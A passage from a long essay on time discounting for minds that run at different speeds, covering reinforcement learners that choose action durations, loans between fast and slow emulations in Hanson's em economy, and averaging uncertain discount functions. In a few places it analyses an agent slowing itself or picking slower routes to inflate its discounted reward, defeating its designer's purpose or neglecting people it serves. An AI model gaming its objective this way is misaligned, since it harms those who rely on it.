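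Control over speed also weakens promises a mind makes to itself if they are measured in subjective time. If it forbids its later self to touch some savings for ten subjective years, the later self can run at k = 1,000 and have the money in under four calendar days. Miller and Yampolskiy described a version of this, in which an AGI under instructions from its past self changes how much time passes for it by flying near the speed of light or approaching a black hole. Its earlier self would have to plan for such countermeasures. A digital mind can do the same by changing its speed, so a promise of this kind should name a calendar date.

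### Programs that choose how long their actions last

Some reinforcement learners already control part of their own discounting. *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (Karimi, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that chooses both a movement and its duration d. The program weights whatever follows the movement by exp(−λd), where λ is the discount rate per second, so choosing a duration also sets the discount factor. At the rate they used, the factor is 0.98 after a twentieth of a second and 0.67 after a full second.

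As in other semi-Markov models, this means the program cannot bring a reward closer, because twenty short movements also reduce the weight to 0.67.

Discounting once per decision creates a problem when an agent can choose how long its actions last. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (Williams, Schlossman and colleagues, 2021) analysed a program that receives a single reward at the end of H actions, weighted by γ^(H−1). The program therefore does better with fewer, longer actions. Its simulated space shuttle could choose actions of 2 to 30 seconds. With γ = 0.99, the final reward for a ten-minute glide would have a weight of 0.05 with two-second actions and 0.83 with thirty-second actions, even though the shuttle would land at the same moment.

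A program that discounts per decision may choose the slower of two routes to a reward. Suppose one route is a single 60-second action and the other is three five-second actions. At γ = 0.9 per decision, the weights are 1 and 0.81, so the program chooses the 60-second route over the 15-second one. At γ = 0.99 per second, the weights are 0.55 and 0.86, so it chooses the 15-second route.

Williams and colleagues saw the preference for long actions as useful because it makes a program explore more of its surroundings during training. Their trained controllers mostly chose long actions and shortened them near the target, where accuracy mattered. But discounting was probably not the main reason, because the researchers set γ at 0.9999, which would give the two ten-minute glides nearly equal weights of 0.97 and 0.998.

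Discounting per decision does no such harm when the agent cannot choose the durations. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025), in *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, trained a program to send lifts to passengers in a university building. It makes a decision whenever someone calls a lift, which may be a tenth of a second or several hours after the previous call. They found that discounting per decision worked better than discounting per tenth of a second. Thousands of tenths of a second can pass between calls at night, so discounting each one shrinks the value of everything after the next call towards zero and makes learning unstable. Discounting per decision ignores the length of these gaps, but this loses little information because very little happens during them.

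Engineers who want longer actions can penalize decisions directly, without changing the discounting. Karimi and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty each time their program decides. An earlier paper, *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), shows that longer actions spread each penalty over more steps. If a program has a 90% chance of continuing its current action at each step, the average penalty per step is a tenth of what it would be if the program made a new choice every time.

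*TARC* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of penalty to a four-legged robot, while still discounting by wall-clock time. The robot makes about 17 decisions a second while it stands still and up to 50 when somebody pushes it. In tests on the real machine, it scored better than a controller that always made 50 decisions a second, with fewer than half as many decisions. It behaves like an agent that decides faster only when doing so is useful.

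An agent could also, in principle, learn its own sense of time. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) gave a program in a world of food and predators a learned signal for felt duration, which made it more impatient when a lot was happening. The signal changed the discount factor by less than 0.03%. The design allowed little more than that, since even doubling the felt duration would have lowered the factor only from 0.99 to 0.989.

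### A shorter wait or a trick of the clock?

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not choose to change its utility function or its discounting. The agent judges every change by its present values, and by those values, it gains nothing from acting on different ones later. The proof leaves out changes to hardware, which Hibbard says the agent may make. The proof therefore may not rule out a mind slowing itself down, even though this can look like tampering with its own values to get a better score.

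Slowing down changes a mind's hardware but leaves its discount rate at 3% per subjective year. Fewer subjective years then pass before the reward arrives, so the mind is better off by the standard it held before slowing down. It also will not reverse the plan halfway through, because it foresees its own changes of speed.

Slowing down can also make the reward bigger. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a reward that grows by the same amount each year, such as a resource that accumulates steadily. The best time to collect it is after 1/r years, where r is the agent's total discount rate. With h = 1% and a subjective rate of 3%, that is 25 years at human speed, 77 years at k = 0.1 and 12 days at k = 1,000. Slowing down lowers the psychological part of r but doesn't change h. They conclude that an agent does well to reduce discounting that is merely psychological, though environmental hazards may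 be beyond its control.

Whether it is a flaw for an agent to slow down to reduce its discounting depends on what the discounting is for. The engineer of a delivery robot wants the parcel to arrive soon and uses the number of decisions as a rough measure of delay, so a robot that takes a slower route to lower that number defeats the engineer's purpose. But if a mind dislikes waiting itself, its subjective time measures what it dislikes, and slowing down is as reasonable as sleeping through a night flight.

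Slowing down is much less reasonable when the rewards belong to other people. Suppose a mind looks after a town's water supply and discounts the townspeople's welfare, worth w per calendar year, by its own clock. Leaving risk aside, it values their future at w/(ρk), which is 33.3w at human speed (k = 1) and 3,333w at k = 0.01. Slowing down a hundredfold makes the town's future a hundred times as valuable to the mind, but the townspeople gain nothing, and the mind takes a hundred times as long to notice a broken pump. The mind would lose this incentive to slow down if it discounted only its own experiences by subjective time.

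## What happens when fast and slow agents lend to each other?

Two minds with the same impatience can both gain from a loan if they run at different speeds. Suppose one runs at human speed and the other ten times faster, and both discount at 3% per subjective year. Per calendar year, the slow mind discounts at 3% and the fast one at 30%. The slow mind would lend 100 units for a year if it got at least 103.05 back, and the fast mind would repay as much as 134.99. If they settle on 115, the slow mind values the repayment at 111.60 on the day it lends, so it gains 11.60. The fast mind receives 100 and values the repayment at 85.19, so it gains 14.81.

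Any interest rate between 3% and 30% per calendar year suits both the lender and the borrower. The borrower experiences ten subjective years per calendar year, but the contract uses calendar dates, so interest accrues in calendar time for both sides, as in Krugman's theorem. If both minds discounted at 3% per calendar year, both would break even at a repayment of exactly 103.05, and neither could gain from the loan.

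The size of the loan depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls as a mind spends more. Suppose each mind receives 100 now and 100 in a year, and doubling its spending always adds the same amount to its well-being. In a competitive market, the fast mind would borrow 6.19 now and repay 7.29 in a year, an interest rate of 17.9%. A further loan would gain them nothing, because the slow mind has become less willing to give up spending now and the fast mind less eager for more.

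### Fast debtors and slow creditors

A commenter in the cryonics thread predicted that slow uploads would be more willing to lend at calendar interest rates, and that fast uploads would end up in debt to them. The commenter didn't think this would do much harm, because the fast uploads could probably earn more and afford the interest. Ordinary humans, too slow to compete with uploads at intellectual work, would survive by collecting interest from them.

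Higher earnings do help, provided there is enough paid work at the higher speed. Suppose a mind has 10 units left per subjective year after paying for necessities. At 15% interest per calendar year, a mind at human speed could pay interest indefinitely on a debt of about 67, and a mind at k = 10 on a debt of about 667. But the debt a mind can carry depends on its surplus, and its expenses may also rise with speed. The same commenter noted that an upload on fast hardware might need a larger endowment because its cable television bill would arrive every subjective month.

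Another participant doubted that minds of very different speeds would lend to each other directly, because a much slower lender couldn't keep track of who was worth lending to and a much faster borrower wouldn't have the patience to wait for a decision. A human banker who takes one day to consider an application keeps an applicant at k = 1,000 waiting for 2.7 subjective years. At a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, that delay reduces the loan's value to the applicant by about 8%. If the banker doesn't check on the borrower for a month after signing, the borrower lives through 83 subjective years in that time.

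The participant suggested that layers of lenders might pass money between speed zones instead. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a society of brain emulations, Hanson (2016) expects the emulations' speeds to cluster into groups, each about eight times as fast as the one below. Three intermediaries running at 8, 64 and 512 times human speed could then connect a human saver to a borrower at k = 1,000, and nobody in the chain would deal with anyone more than eight times faster. Each intermediary would charge a fee, but the gap between the saver's 3% a year and the borrower's 3,000% would easily cover the fees.

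### The break-even speed in Hanson's economy

In Hanson's scenario, factories can produce new workers as fast as they can build hardware, so the economy grows far faster. He told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that it might double about every month, compared with every 15 years now. The typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human, so it would experience roughly a subjective century during each doubling.

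Doubling every month means a continuous growth rate of 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3 per calendar year (832%). For a mind at k = 1,000, that is only 0.83% per subjective year. Now add two assumptions to the scenario: interest equals the growth rate, and every mind discounts at 3% per subjective year. A mind is then indifferent between lending and borrowing when its calendar discount rate equals the interest rate, at

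k = r/ρ = 8.32/0.03 ≈ 277.

Slower minds lend to faster ones. The table shows how each would judge lending 100 units and getting 200 back a month later.

| Running speed k | Subjective length of the month | Present worth of 200 in a month | Preferred side of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 199.50 | Lender |
| 100 | 8.3 years | 155.76 | Lender |
| 277 | 23.1 years | 100 | Indifferent |
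| 1,000 | 83 years | 16.42 | Borrower |

At the break-even speed, a month contains 23.1 subjective years, the time value takes to halve at a 3% discount rate. The loan doubles in the same month, so the two effects cancel. The typical em would give up less than 17 units today for 200 next month, while a human would give up almost 200. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, similarly concluded that interest rates would seem smaller to fast uploads, so investing would attract them less if their values stayed the same.

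The break-even speed of 277 is sensitive to both assumptions. *The Age of Em* puts the doubling time at a few weeks. If it were two weeks, the break-even speed would be about 600. If ems discounted at 0.83% per subjective year instead of 3%, the break-even speed would be 1,000, which is the typical em's speed, so the typical em would have no reason to borrow or lend.

Hanson's account of human impatience suggests that ems might become more patient than their human originals. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, uses 3% a year as the typical human discount rate and explains it by evolution. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so the value placed on future returns should halve about once a generation. An exact copy carries all of them, which removes that reason for discounting. In the 1994 essay, Hanson also expects selection among uploads to favour values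 that bring a family of copies the highest long-term return.

This could take a while, and the genetic explanation of human discounting may be wrong. Hanson repeats it in his blog post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, and a reader objected that most human discounting comes from ageing. Ems would not escape ageing entirely, since Hanson expects their minds to become too inflexible for competitive work within a few subjective centuries.

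### Rising incomes, limited credit and broken promises

Interest rates depend on growth as well as impatience, because people who expect to be richer next year have less reason to save. By the Keynes–Ramsey rule, someone whose income grows at rate g is content neither to save nor to borrow when

r = ρk + ηg,

where η, as before, measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, use the human case (k = 1) to argue that markets expecting explosive growth from AI would already show high interest rates. With ρ at 1% and η at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% lifts the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

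If η were 1 and everyone's wages grew as fast as Hanson's economy, a mind would save only at interest rates above 8.3 + 0.03k. That threshold is above the assumed rate of 8.3 at every speed, so nobody would want to lend and there would be no break-even speed. But in Hanson's scenario the growth goes mostly into more ems. Competition from copies holds wages to within about four times the cost of hardware, so a working em can expect little income growth, and 277 remains a reasonable first estimate of the break-even speed for ems who live on wages.

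The assumption that interest equals growth is shakier. If minds at k = 1,000 owned most of the wealth and discounted at 3% per subjective year, they would keep it only if it returned about 3,000% per calendar year. Hanson's 1994 essay predicts that market rates would rise with upload speed if fast uploads could also build wealth proportionally faster. Slower individuals would then be much more tempted to save. However, *The Age of Em* doubts that speed alone would add much to growth, since production also depends on how fast factories can duplicate themselves. Without enough projects that pay 3,000%, the fast owners would spend their capital, and the rate would depend increasingly on how much slower minds were willing to lend.

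Some fast minds would borrow even if they were perfectly patient. In the 1994 essay, an upload that expects good wages may agree to be copied even though the copy will start life owing the price of its brain and body. The loan pays for something productive, as a business loan does. So even if ems were deep in debt to humans, that would not show that they discounted by subjective time.

These debts are repaid only if the borrower is able and willing, and workers near subsistence have little to spare. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse any upload whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once. *The Age of Em* extends this by making the "clan", all the copies of one original human, a unit of finance and liability. Clan liability would also help with long loans. A typical em lives 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, so it would retire long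 before a one-year loan came due, but younger copies in its clan may still be working then.

The lender's risk may also depend on how fast the borrowers think. The earlier risk formula used the rate of wars in calendar time, but if a whole society thinks 1,000 times faster, its politics may speed up too. Hanson warns that instability in em civilisation would limit the lifespans of humans and slow em retirees. Suppose an upheaval that wiped out all debts happened on average once every 120 subjective years for the ems. That is 8.3 times per calendar year, enough to cancel the expected return from lending at the growth rate. Lenders who foresaw this would demand more interest, and fewer ems would want to borrow.

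### Who ends up with the capital?

If slow minds keep lending and fast minds keep borrowing, wealth moves from the fast minds to the slow ones. Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) describes where this leads for human families. People whose discount rate is above the interest rate let their consumption fall, use up their capital and then borrow as much as they can. The simplest limit on their debt is the amount that leaves them just enough to live on after paying the interest. People whose discount rate is below the interest rate save. If families live forever and differ in patience, Ramsey's economy ends with a thrifty class that has all the income it could enjoy and an improvident class at subsistence.

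The economist Hayashi describes the division at a fixed interest rate more starkly, saying that one group's wealth shrinks towards nothing or subsistence while the other's grows without limit. In a whole economy, however, the savers' growing capital pushes the interest rate down until only the most patient still want to save. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, formalized this for households that earn wages but cannot borrow against them. In the long run, the most patient households own all the capital, the interest rate equals their discount rate, and everyone else lives on wages.

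These results concern human families, but the mathematics requires only a discount rate per calendar year, which is ρk for a subjective discounter. Suppose three minds run at speeds of 0.1, 1 and 10, and all discount at 3% per subjective year. Their calendar rates are 0.3%, 3% and 30%, so in Becker's model the slowest mind ends up with the capital and the interest rate falls to 0.3%.

How long this takes also depends on speed. Suppose the minds live entirely on their capital and, as in the first example, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of well-being. Each mind then spends a fraction ρk of its wealth per calendar year, so its wealth grows at r − ρk. Whatever the interest rate, the human-speed mind's wealth doubles relative to that of the mind at k = 10 every 2.6 years, while the mind at k = 0.1 takes about 26 years to double its wealth relative to the human-speed mind's.

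A fast mind that discounts by the wall clock at 3% per calendar year is as patient as a human, whatever its speed. Suppose two minds at k = 1,000 in Hanson's economy, one using each clock, both start with 100 units and live on interest, with the interest rate equal to the economy's growth rate. After a month, the wall-clock discounter has just under 200 units and the subjective discounter has 16. The wall-clock discounter could also earn a fast mind's wages. If both kinds existed, wall-clock discounters would come to hold most of the wealth owned by fast minds, although getting rich doesn't show that a mind has chosen the right clock.

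Subjective discounters could match that patience by slowing down, but at very low speeds they would struggle to manage their investments. Memory costs limit how slowly an em can run economically. Using estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity from AI Impacts, Hanson put that limit between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. At the middle speed, two calendar years, which is as long as *The Age of Em* expects the whole em era to last, would take about six thousandths of a subjective second. An em running that slowly would not have time to read a bank statement, so it would need trustees who were both fast and honest.

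Moderately slow minds look more useful. In the post *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson suggests having slower ems make long-term decisions because they would naturally take longer views. He also predicts that competition will eventually favour organisations that can plan for the distant future. In a review of Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*, he describes how an organisation that reinvested nearly all its returns could come to own most of the world's assets. Its growing holdings would then drive down the rate of return, much as in Becker's model.

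No such owner has appeared among humans. One obstacle is the law, which Hanson says has deliberately limited the power of the dead over property, for example through the rule against perpetuities. *Long Legacies* offers other reasons why patient institutions haven't taken over, even though returns have long been well above growth rates. Human genes may still control how much cultures discount the future, people may be too bad at long-term planning to be trusted with the money, or cultures may be slow to learn. Hanson leans towards the last explanation.

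Death can also prevent the most patient group from owning all the capital. Ramsey considers people who don't care about their heirs and spend their savings before they die. The young start with nothing, so patient people cannot accumulate forever. Minds with backups could live much longer, which would remove this limit on accumulation.

Copying might also give faster minds a reason to save. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) study an economy where new agents keep arriving without any wealth. They prove that it can settle into a pattern where the most patient agents own everything or one where less patient agents hold capital too. The second is possible because somebody has to keep saving to equip the newcomers, which can keep the interest rate high enough to attract other savers. Em copies that start with no savings would be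 such newcomers, and in Hanson's scenario they arrive extremely fast. If their arrival kept interest near the growth rate, every mind below k = 277 would have reason to save, not only the slowest. The outcome would also depend on policy, since Bouché and Pakhnin find that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from the first pattern to the second.

### Growing poor without being cheated

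A fast borrower's finances can look disastrous when measured in calendar time. Suppose the minds at k = 1 and k = 10 each start with 100 units, live on that wealth alone and earn 10% per calendar year. At first both spend 3 units per subjective year. Ten calendar years later, the slow mind has 201 units and the fast one has 13.5. But the fast mind has lived through 100 subjective years, and its wealth has fallen by only about 2% in each. If it knew its speed from the start, it has followed its original plan and would make the same choices again.

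This distinguishes the fast mind from the victim of a money pump, who ends up with less than they could have had for certain. The fast mind would still borrow if it knew everything its lender knows. A lender with no competitors could demand a repayment of 134.98 on a one-year loan of 100 and keep almost all the gain. That may be unfair, but it is not a money pump, because the borrower would still be slightly better off by its own standard than without the loan.

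A lender who conceals a coming change of speed does profit from the borrower's ignorance, like the trader who knew about the upgrade. Suppose the mind at k = 10 borrows 100 and agrees to repay 115 in a year, but its host slows it to human speed just after it spends the money. The mind now values the repayment at 111.60 instead of 85.19, which is more than the 100 it received.

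## What should an agent do if it is unsure which clock its values follow?

An emulation inherits its original's impatience with no record of which clock that impatience follows, and the arguments for each clock leave room for doubt. Suppose a mind at k = 1,000 has weighed them and thinks it equally likely that it should discount at 3% per calendar year or at 3% per subjective year. It could treat this doubt like any other gamble and average the two discount functions. A reward t calendar years away would then have the weight

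W(t) = 0.5 exp(−0.03t) + 0.5 exp(−30t).

The discount rate of this average starts at about 15 per calendar year, halfway between 0.03 and 30, and falls to 0.03 well within a year.

| Delay | Wall-clock weight | Subjective weight | Average weight | Discount rate of the average, per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,502% |
| 1 day | 0.9999 | 0.921 | 0.961 | 1,440% |
| 1 week | 0.999 | 0.563 | 0.781 | 1,083% |
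| 1 month | 0.998 | 0.082 | 0.540 | 231% |
| 3 months | 0.993 | 0.0006 | 0.497 | 4.7% |
| 1 year | 0.970 | almost 0 | 0.485 | 3.0% |

After three months, the subjective discount function is so close to zero that it hardly affects the discount rate. The mind is therefore extremely impatient about the next few weeks, but as patient as a human when it compares two later dates.

Weitzman (1998) found the same pattern in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, which is about public projects with effects that last for centuries. Nobody knows what return capital will earn that far ahead. Weitzman argued that a planner who gives probabilities to several possible rates should average the discount factors and not the rates. The rate of the averaged factor is

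R(t) = Σ wⱼ(t) rⱼ,

where rⱼ is a possible rate and wⱼ(t) is the share of the averaged factor that comes from it. High rates lose their share fastest, so R(t) falls towards the lowest possible rate. If the mind averaged its two rates instead, it would discount at a constant 15 per year, and a reward one year away would have a weight of about one in 3.3 million instead of 0.485.

Weitzman also showed that when each possible rate is constant, R(t) falls at a speed equal to the variance of those rates, weighted by the same shares. The mind's two rates differ by a factor of a thousand, so the variance is large enough that R(t) drops by about 0.6 on the first day. The wall-clock rate is the lower one only because the mind runs fast. At k = 0.1, the subjective rate would be lower, at 0.3% per calendar year, and the average would approach it over a century or two.

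In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) reached a similar result for risk. A known, constant hazard gives exponential discounting, but someone who doesn't know the hazard should average the discount weights over the possible hazards. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives as examples an animal whose food store may be raided and a lender whose debtor may default. If the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean a, the average weight at delay t is exactly 1/(1 + at), the standard hyperbolic curve.

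The lender learns something about the hazard each month the debtor pays, but waiting a year gives the mind no evidence about which clock its values follow.

### Starting afresh or carrying the weights forward

Suppose the mind can receive 100 units in one year or 110 in 1.1 years, and can delay the decision until the first year ends. The extra tenth of a year is about five weeks of wall-clock time and a hundred subjective years. Today the mind values the two rewards at 48.5 and 53.2, so it plans to wait for the 110.

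A year later, it still thinks its values are equally likely to follow either clock. If it starts afresh and gives the clocks equal weight again, the 110 is worth only 57.6, so it takes the 100. It has reversed its plan without learning anything or changing speed.

The mind could instead keep its original weights and let both discount functions continue to shrink from the first day. The wall-clock function would then be 0.970 and the subjective one about 10⁻¹³, so the mind would value the 110 at 109.67 and wait. This policy never leads to a reversal, because it only rescales the original weights, as Lattimore and Hutter require. But the mind would almost ignore the subjective view, which it still considers as likely as not to be right. The subjective function's share of the total falls from 50% to 7.6% in the first month.

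Pitis (2023) studies this dilemma for artificial agents in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. In the main example, an agent chooses at each step between play, worth 0.5, and work, worth 0.3. It multiplies the value of play by 0.5 for each step of delay, and the value of work by 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00 in total, working forever 3.00, and playing once before working forever 3.20. The agent therefore plays, planning to start work at the next step. But at the next step it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, the option it ranked last.

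Pitis proved that no fixed weights on the two objectives can prevent such reversals in general when their discount factors differ. The agent can avoid them by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing again is then worth 0.25 and working is worth 0.27, so the agent works. This method requires the agent to remember one extra number for each objective. "Non-Markovian" in the title means that the reward depends on the agent's history as well as on its present situation.

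The example of the procrastinator strongly supports carrying weights forward. An agent that keeps resetting them can end up with the outcome it ranked last all along, and it might also pay others to hold it to its plans.

The objection to carrying is that it lets the preferences of the first moment govern all later ones, which Pitis calls a "first period dictatorship". Suppose somebody starts a second mind after the year is up, with the same speed and the same 50/50 uncertainty about which clock to follow. If both minds are offered the same choice, the new one takes the 100 and the old one waits, although they agree about everything and face the same delay. The old mind's choices also depend on when it first considered the question. If it had done so a month later, it would now give the subjective function about 12 times as much weight.

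The subjective view determines the ratios between its weights but not their overall size. A mind certain of the subjective clock could multiply all its weights by ten trillion without changing any of its choices. When the year is up, it would compare the 100 and the 110 in the same way whether it gave an immediate reward a weight of 1 or 10⁻¹³. The size matters only when the mind combines these weights with those of another view. A defender of carrying could argue that the mind may neglect the subjective view after a year because that view gives little weight to rewards a year away, but this argument relies on a size that the view doesn't determine.

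The near-total neglect also depends on exponential discounting. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016) prove in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* that an average of hyperbolic functions behaves in the long run as if its parameter were the harmonic mean of the possible ones, rather than the lowest. For a mind unsure whether to use 1/(1 + 0.03t) or 1/(1 + 30t), the harmonic mean would be about 0.06. The second function would still supply 3% of the total after a year, and its share would never fall below about 0.1%. The mind could carry its weights forward without neglecting either view, though each hyperbolic function would cause reversals of its own if the mind measured every delay from the present.

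Pitis offers two compromises. In one, the agent carries its weights forward for a fixed number of steps and then resets them. The procrastinator would then play once in each period and work the rest of the time. In the other, which Pitis calls historical discounting, the agent mixes its carried weights with fresh ones at every step, so old preferences fade gradually.

The second compromise could work for the mind with two clocks. Suppose it updates its weights once a calendar week, using 98% carried weights and 2% fresh ones, and rescales them each time so that the wall-clock weight stays the same. The subjective share settles at about 4%. After a year, the mind values the 110 at about 105 and keeps to its plan. If the mixture were 90% and 10%, the share would settle at 17%, the 110 would be worth about 92, and the mind would reverse. A small fresh component therefore gives the subjective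 view some influence at little risk to this plan. However, the mathematics does not determine the right mixture, and a better offer for the earlier date could still cause a reversal.

### Putting the two clocks on one scale

The mind has so far set both weights to 1 for today, because a reward that arrives now involves no delay on either clock. A mind certain of either clock would count that reward in full.

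But equal weights today give the two views very unequal influence over the future as a whole. Added up over all time, the wall-clock weights come to 1/0.03 = 33.3 calendar years, and the subjective weights to 1/30 of a calendar year, or about 12 days. To give both views the same total, the mind has to multiply the subjective weights by 1,000.

The mind's choices depend on how the two discount functions are scaled. Suppose it can have 100 now or 150 in ten days. If both functions are given a weight of 1 today, the 150 is worth 107.9 now, so the mind waits. If they are instead scaled so that their weights over all time have equal totals, the 150 is worth only 66.1 and the mind takes the 100. Under this second scaling, the subjective function outweighs the wall-clock one for rewards up to 84 days away. Beyond that, the wall-clock function has more weight, as before.

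Equal totals prevent either view from mattering more merely because its weights extend over a longer period, but they also have odd results. A hardware upgrade would increase the subjective clock's influence on today's choices, because the multiplier equals the running speed. And if the mind gave some credence to not discounting at all, that view's weights would add up to infinity, and the mind could not scale them down to a finite total without reducing each of them to zero.

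Even a mind that prefers to set both weights to 1 must choose the date at which they are equal. If that date were one year from now, a reward today would have a weight of 1.03 by the wall clock and about ten trillion by the subjective clock. The mind would follow the subjective clock almost completely for most of the year.

The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle in economics is a version of this problem. A planner unsure of the interest rate can average a project's possible present values, which makes the lowest rate dominate in the long run, or its possible values at some future date, which makes the highest rate dominate. Freeman (2010) proves that averaging future values can reject projects that would increase expected utility, so Weitzman was right to average present values. But the proof requires a measure of utility that stays the same whatever the interest rate turns out to be. The mind has no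 such measure, because it is unsure how to measure the utility of later rewards.

Pitis also leaves the matter open, and lists several possible scales. One uses the discount factor of the most patient objective, and another makes the weights add up to 1 at every step. Pitis calls the choice a normative question and warns researchers against accepting an answer just because it seems to work. The choice has large effects for a fast mind. Setting both weights to 1 today is the most defensible option, because today's reward is the only one on which the two views agree. However, a mind that repeats this reasoning every day will keep resetting the weights.

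### Doubt about speed

Suppose instead that the mind is certain it discounts at 3% per subjective year but doesn't know whether it runs at k = 1 or k = 1,000. If it thinks the two speeds are equally likely, it gives a later reward the same weight W(t) as before.

A mind that is unsure of its speed can find out by checking an outside clock. If it will see one before it has to choose between the 100 and the 110, it can plan for each speed in advance, as it could for an upgrade that might or might not arrive. If it never sees a clock, its preference can still reverse, like that of the earlier mind that ran at a constant but unknown speed. The problem of scale doesn't arise here either, because the mind has the same values at both speeds and counts an immediate reward in full.

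*Hyperbolic Discounting is Rational* argues that hyperbolic discounting can be rational, and exponential discounting irrational, for agents who are unsure of their future discount rates from one period to the next. A mind that expects unpredictable upgrades is in this position, because its discount rate per calendar year depends on hardware it doesn't have yet. The weight it gives to distant dates falls more slowly than its average speed would suggest, because most of that weight comes from the possible futures in which it runs slowest.

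Further thought might resolve the mind's doubt about values by convincing it that one clock is right. If it expects that to happen before the year is up, it can make a plan for each outcome, just as it would for its speed. But doubt about values is probably harder to resolve, because philosophers still disagree about pure time preference, while the mind could check its speed against a clock in almost any data centre.

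An agent that averages over speeds will also prefer an uncertain payment date to a certain one with the same average delay, which many people would find strange. Exponential discounters must have this preference, as DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) explain in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*. A time lottery is a gamble with a fixed prize and a random date. For a subjective discounter at k = 1,000, a certain 100 in ten days is worth 43.98. An equal chance of receiving the 100 now or in twenty days is worth 59.67, because getting it ten days sooner adds more value than getting it ten days later removes. At human speed, the two offers differ by less than a thousandth of a unit.

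For a mind unsure of its speed, any reward with a fixed calendar date is a time lottery in subjective time. A wait of ten calendar days lasts either ten subjective days or 27 subjective years. The mind values 100 units received after that wait at 71.95, but it would value them at only 66.3 if it knew that it ran at the average of the two speeds. If the reward is one calendar year away, the two values are 48.5 and practically zero. By its own standard, the mind should prefer a random speed to a certain one with the same average.

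In an experiment with real payments, DeJarnette and colleagues found that almost all subjects sometimes preferred the certain date. An emulation of one of these people might therefore refuse to average over its possible speeds in this way.

The theory would be hard to repair with a small change. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that within a very broad class of models, even one such preference conflicts with stochastic impatience. Someone is stochastically impatient if, given an even chance of a large prize or a small one, with one arriving early and the other late, they would want the large prize to come early. A theory that keeps this property and allows for a dislike of uncertain dates has to relax one of the standard rules for combining risks across periods.

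### Joint plans by agents at different speeds

Two agents who are each certain of their own values can face the same problem when they plan together. If a human and a copy at k = 1,000 both discount at 3% per subjective year and give each other's preferences equal weight, their joint discount function is again W(t). Each would keep to any plan made alone, but together they would plan to wait for the 110 and later take the 100 instead.

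Anchugina and colleagues repeat an example by the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv about a household of two people, Constantine and Patience. Constantine multiplies a reward by 0.5 for each day of delay, and Patience by 0.8. The household compares 10 units each today with 15 units each tomorrow. The first option is worth 20 in total and the second 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so the household takes the 10 today. If both options come one day later, they are worth 13 and 13.35, and the household prefers to wait for the 15.

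Alcalá shows that such a group can avoid reversals by multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor in each period, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. This is the rule for carrying weights forward, and it is better justified here than for a single mind because each member in Alcalá's model has separate consumption. The impatient members consume more at first, when they care most about it, and the patient members consume more later. As in Ramsey's economy, the most patient member eventually receives almost everything, but by then the others have had the early consumption they wanted.

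A single mind unsure of its clock can't always justify the rule that way. If its first year offered no rewards, it would have gained nothing from its early attention to the subjective clock, but under carrying it would still have to disregard that clock from then on.

Alcalá's group gives up time invariance, so it treats the same delay differently at different dates. Millner and Heal point out that people's own choices can't show whether a group should give up time invariance or time consistency. An individual who discounts exponentially at a constant rate has both properties, so only the group has to choose between them.

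A group could instead agree on a single constant rate. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) describes a proof that one common way of doing this amounts to following a single member's time preference. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) reports that when the group compares only single rewards with known dates, any rate between the members' lowest and highest respects every preference they all share. When the dates are random, a group that maximises expected discounted utility and respects unanimous preferences must again follow one member.

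One natural way to get the single rate is to multiply the discount functions instead of adding them. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) notes that discount factors are multiplicative by nature, and the geometric mean of exp(−0.03t) and exp(−30t) is exp(−15.015t). This function has a constant rate, so the mind would never reverse its preference and would take the 100 over the 110 on both dates.

A constant discount rate can still override a preference that both views share. Suppose the mind can have either 60 units in 0.1 years, or 5 units now and another 100 in 0.2 years.

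| Discount rate per calendar year | 60 in 0.1 years | 5 now and 100 in 0.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (wall clock) | 59.8 | 104.4 |
| 3,000% (subjective clock) | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 1,502% (geometric mean) | 13.4 | 10.0 |

The second offer is better by either clock, because a patient mind wants its 100 and an impatient one wants its 5. But a mind that discounts at the middle rate chooses the 60, because it finds the 5 too small and the 100 too late. A mind unsure which clock is right has no reason to choose the 60, which is the worse offer by both clocks.

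### Following one clock, bargaining and binding

The mind could also follow whichever clock it finds more likely. It would then never need to compare the two scales, and it would keep to its plans as long as its opinion didn't change. But it would ignore how much is at stake. With 51% confidence in the subjective clock, it would take 100 units today over a million in a year, despite a 49% chance that the million is worth about 970,000 now. If its confidence then fell to 49%, it would choose the million instead.

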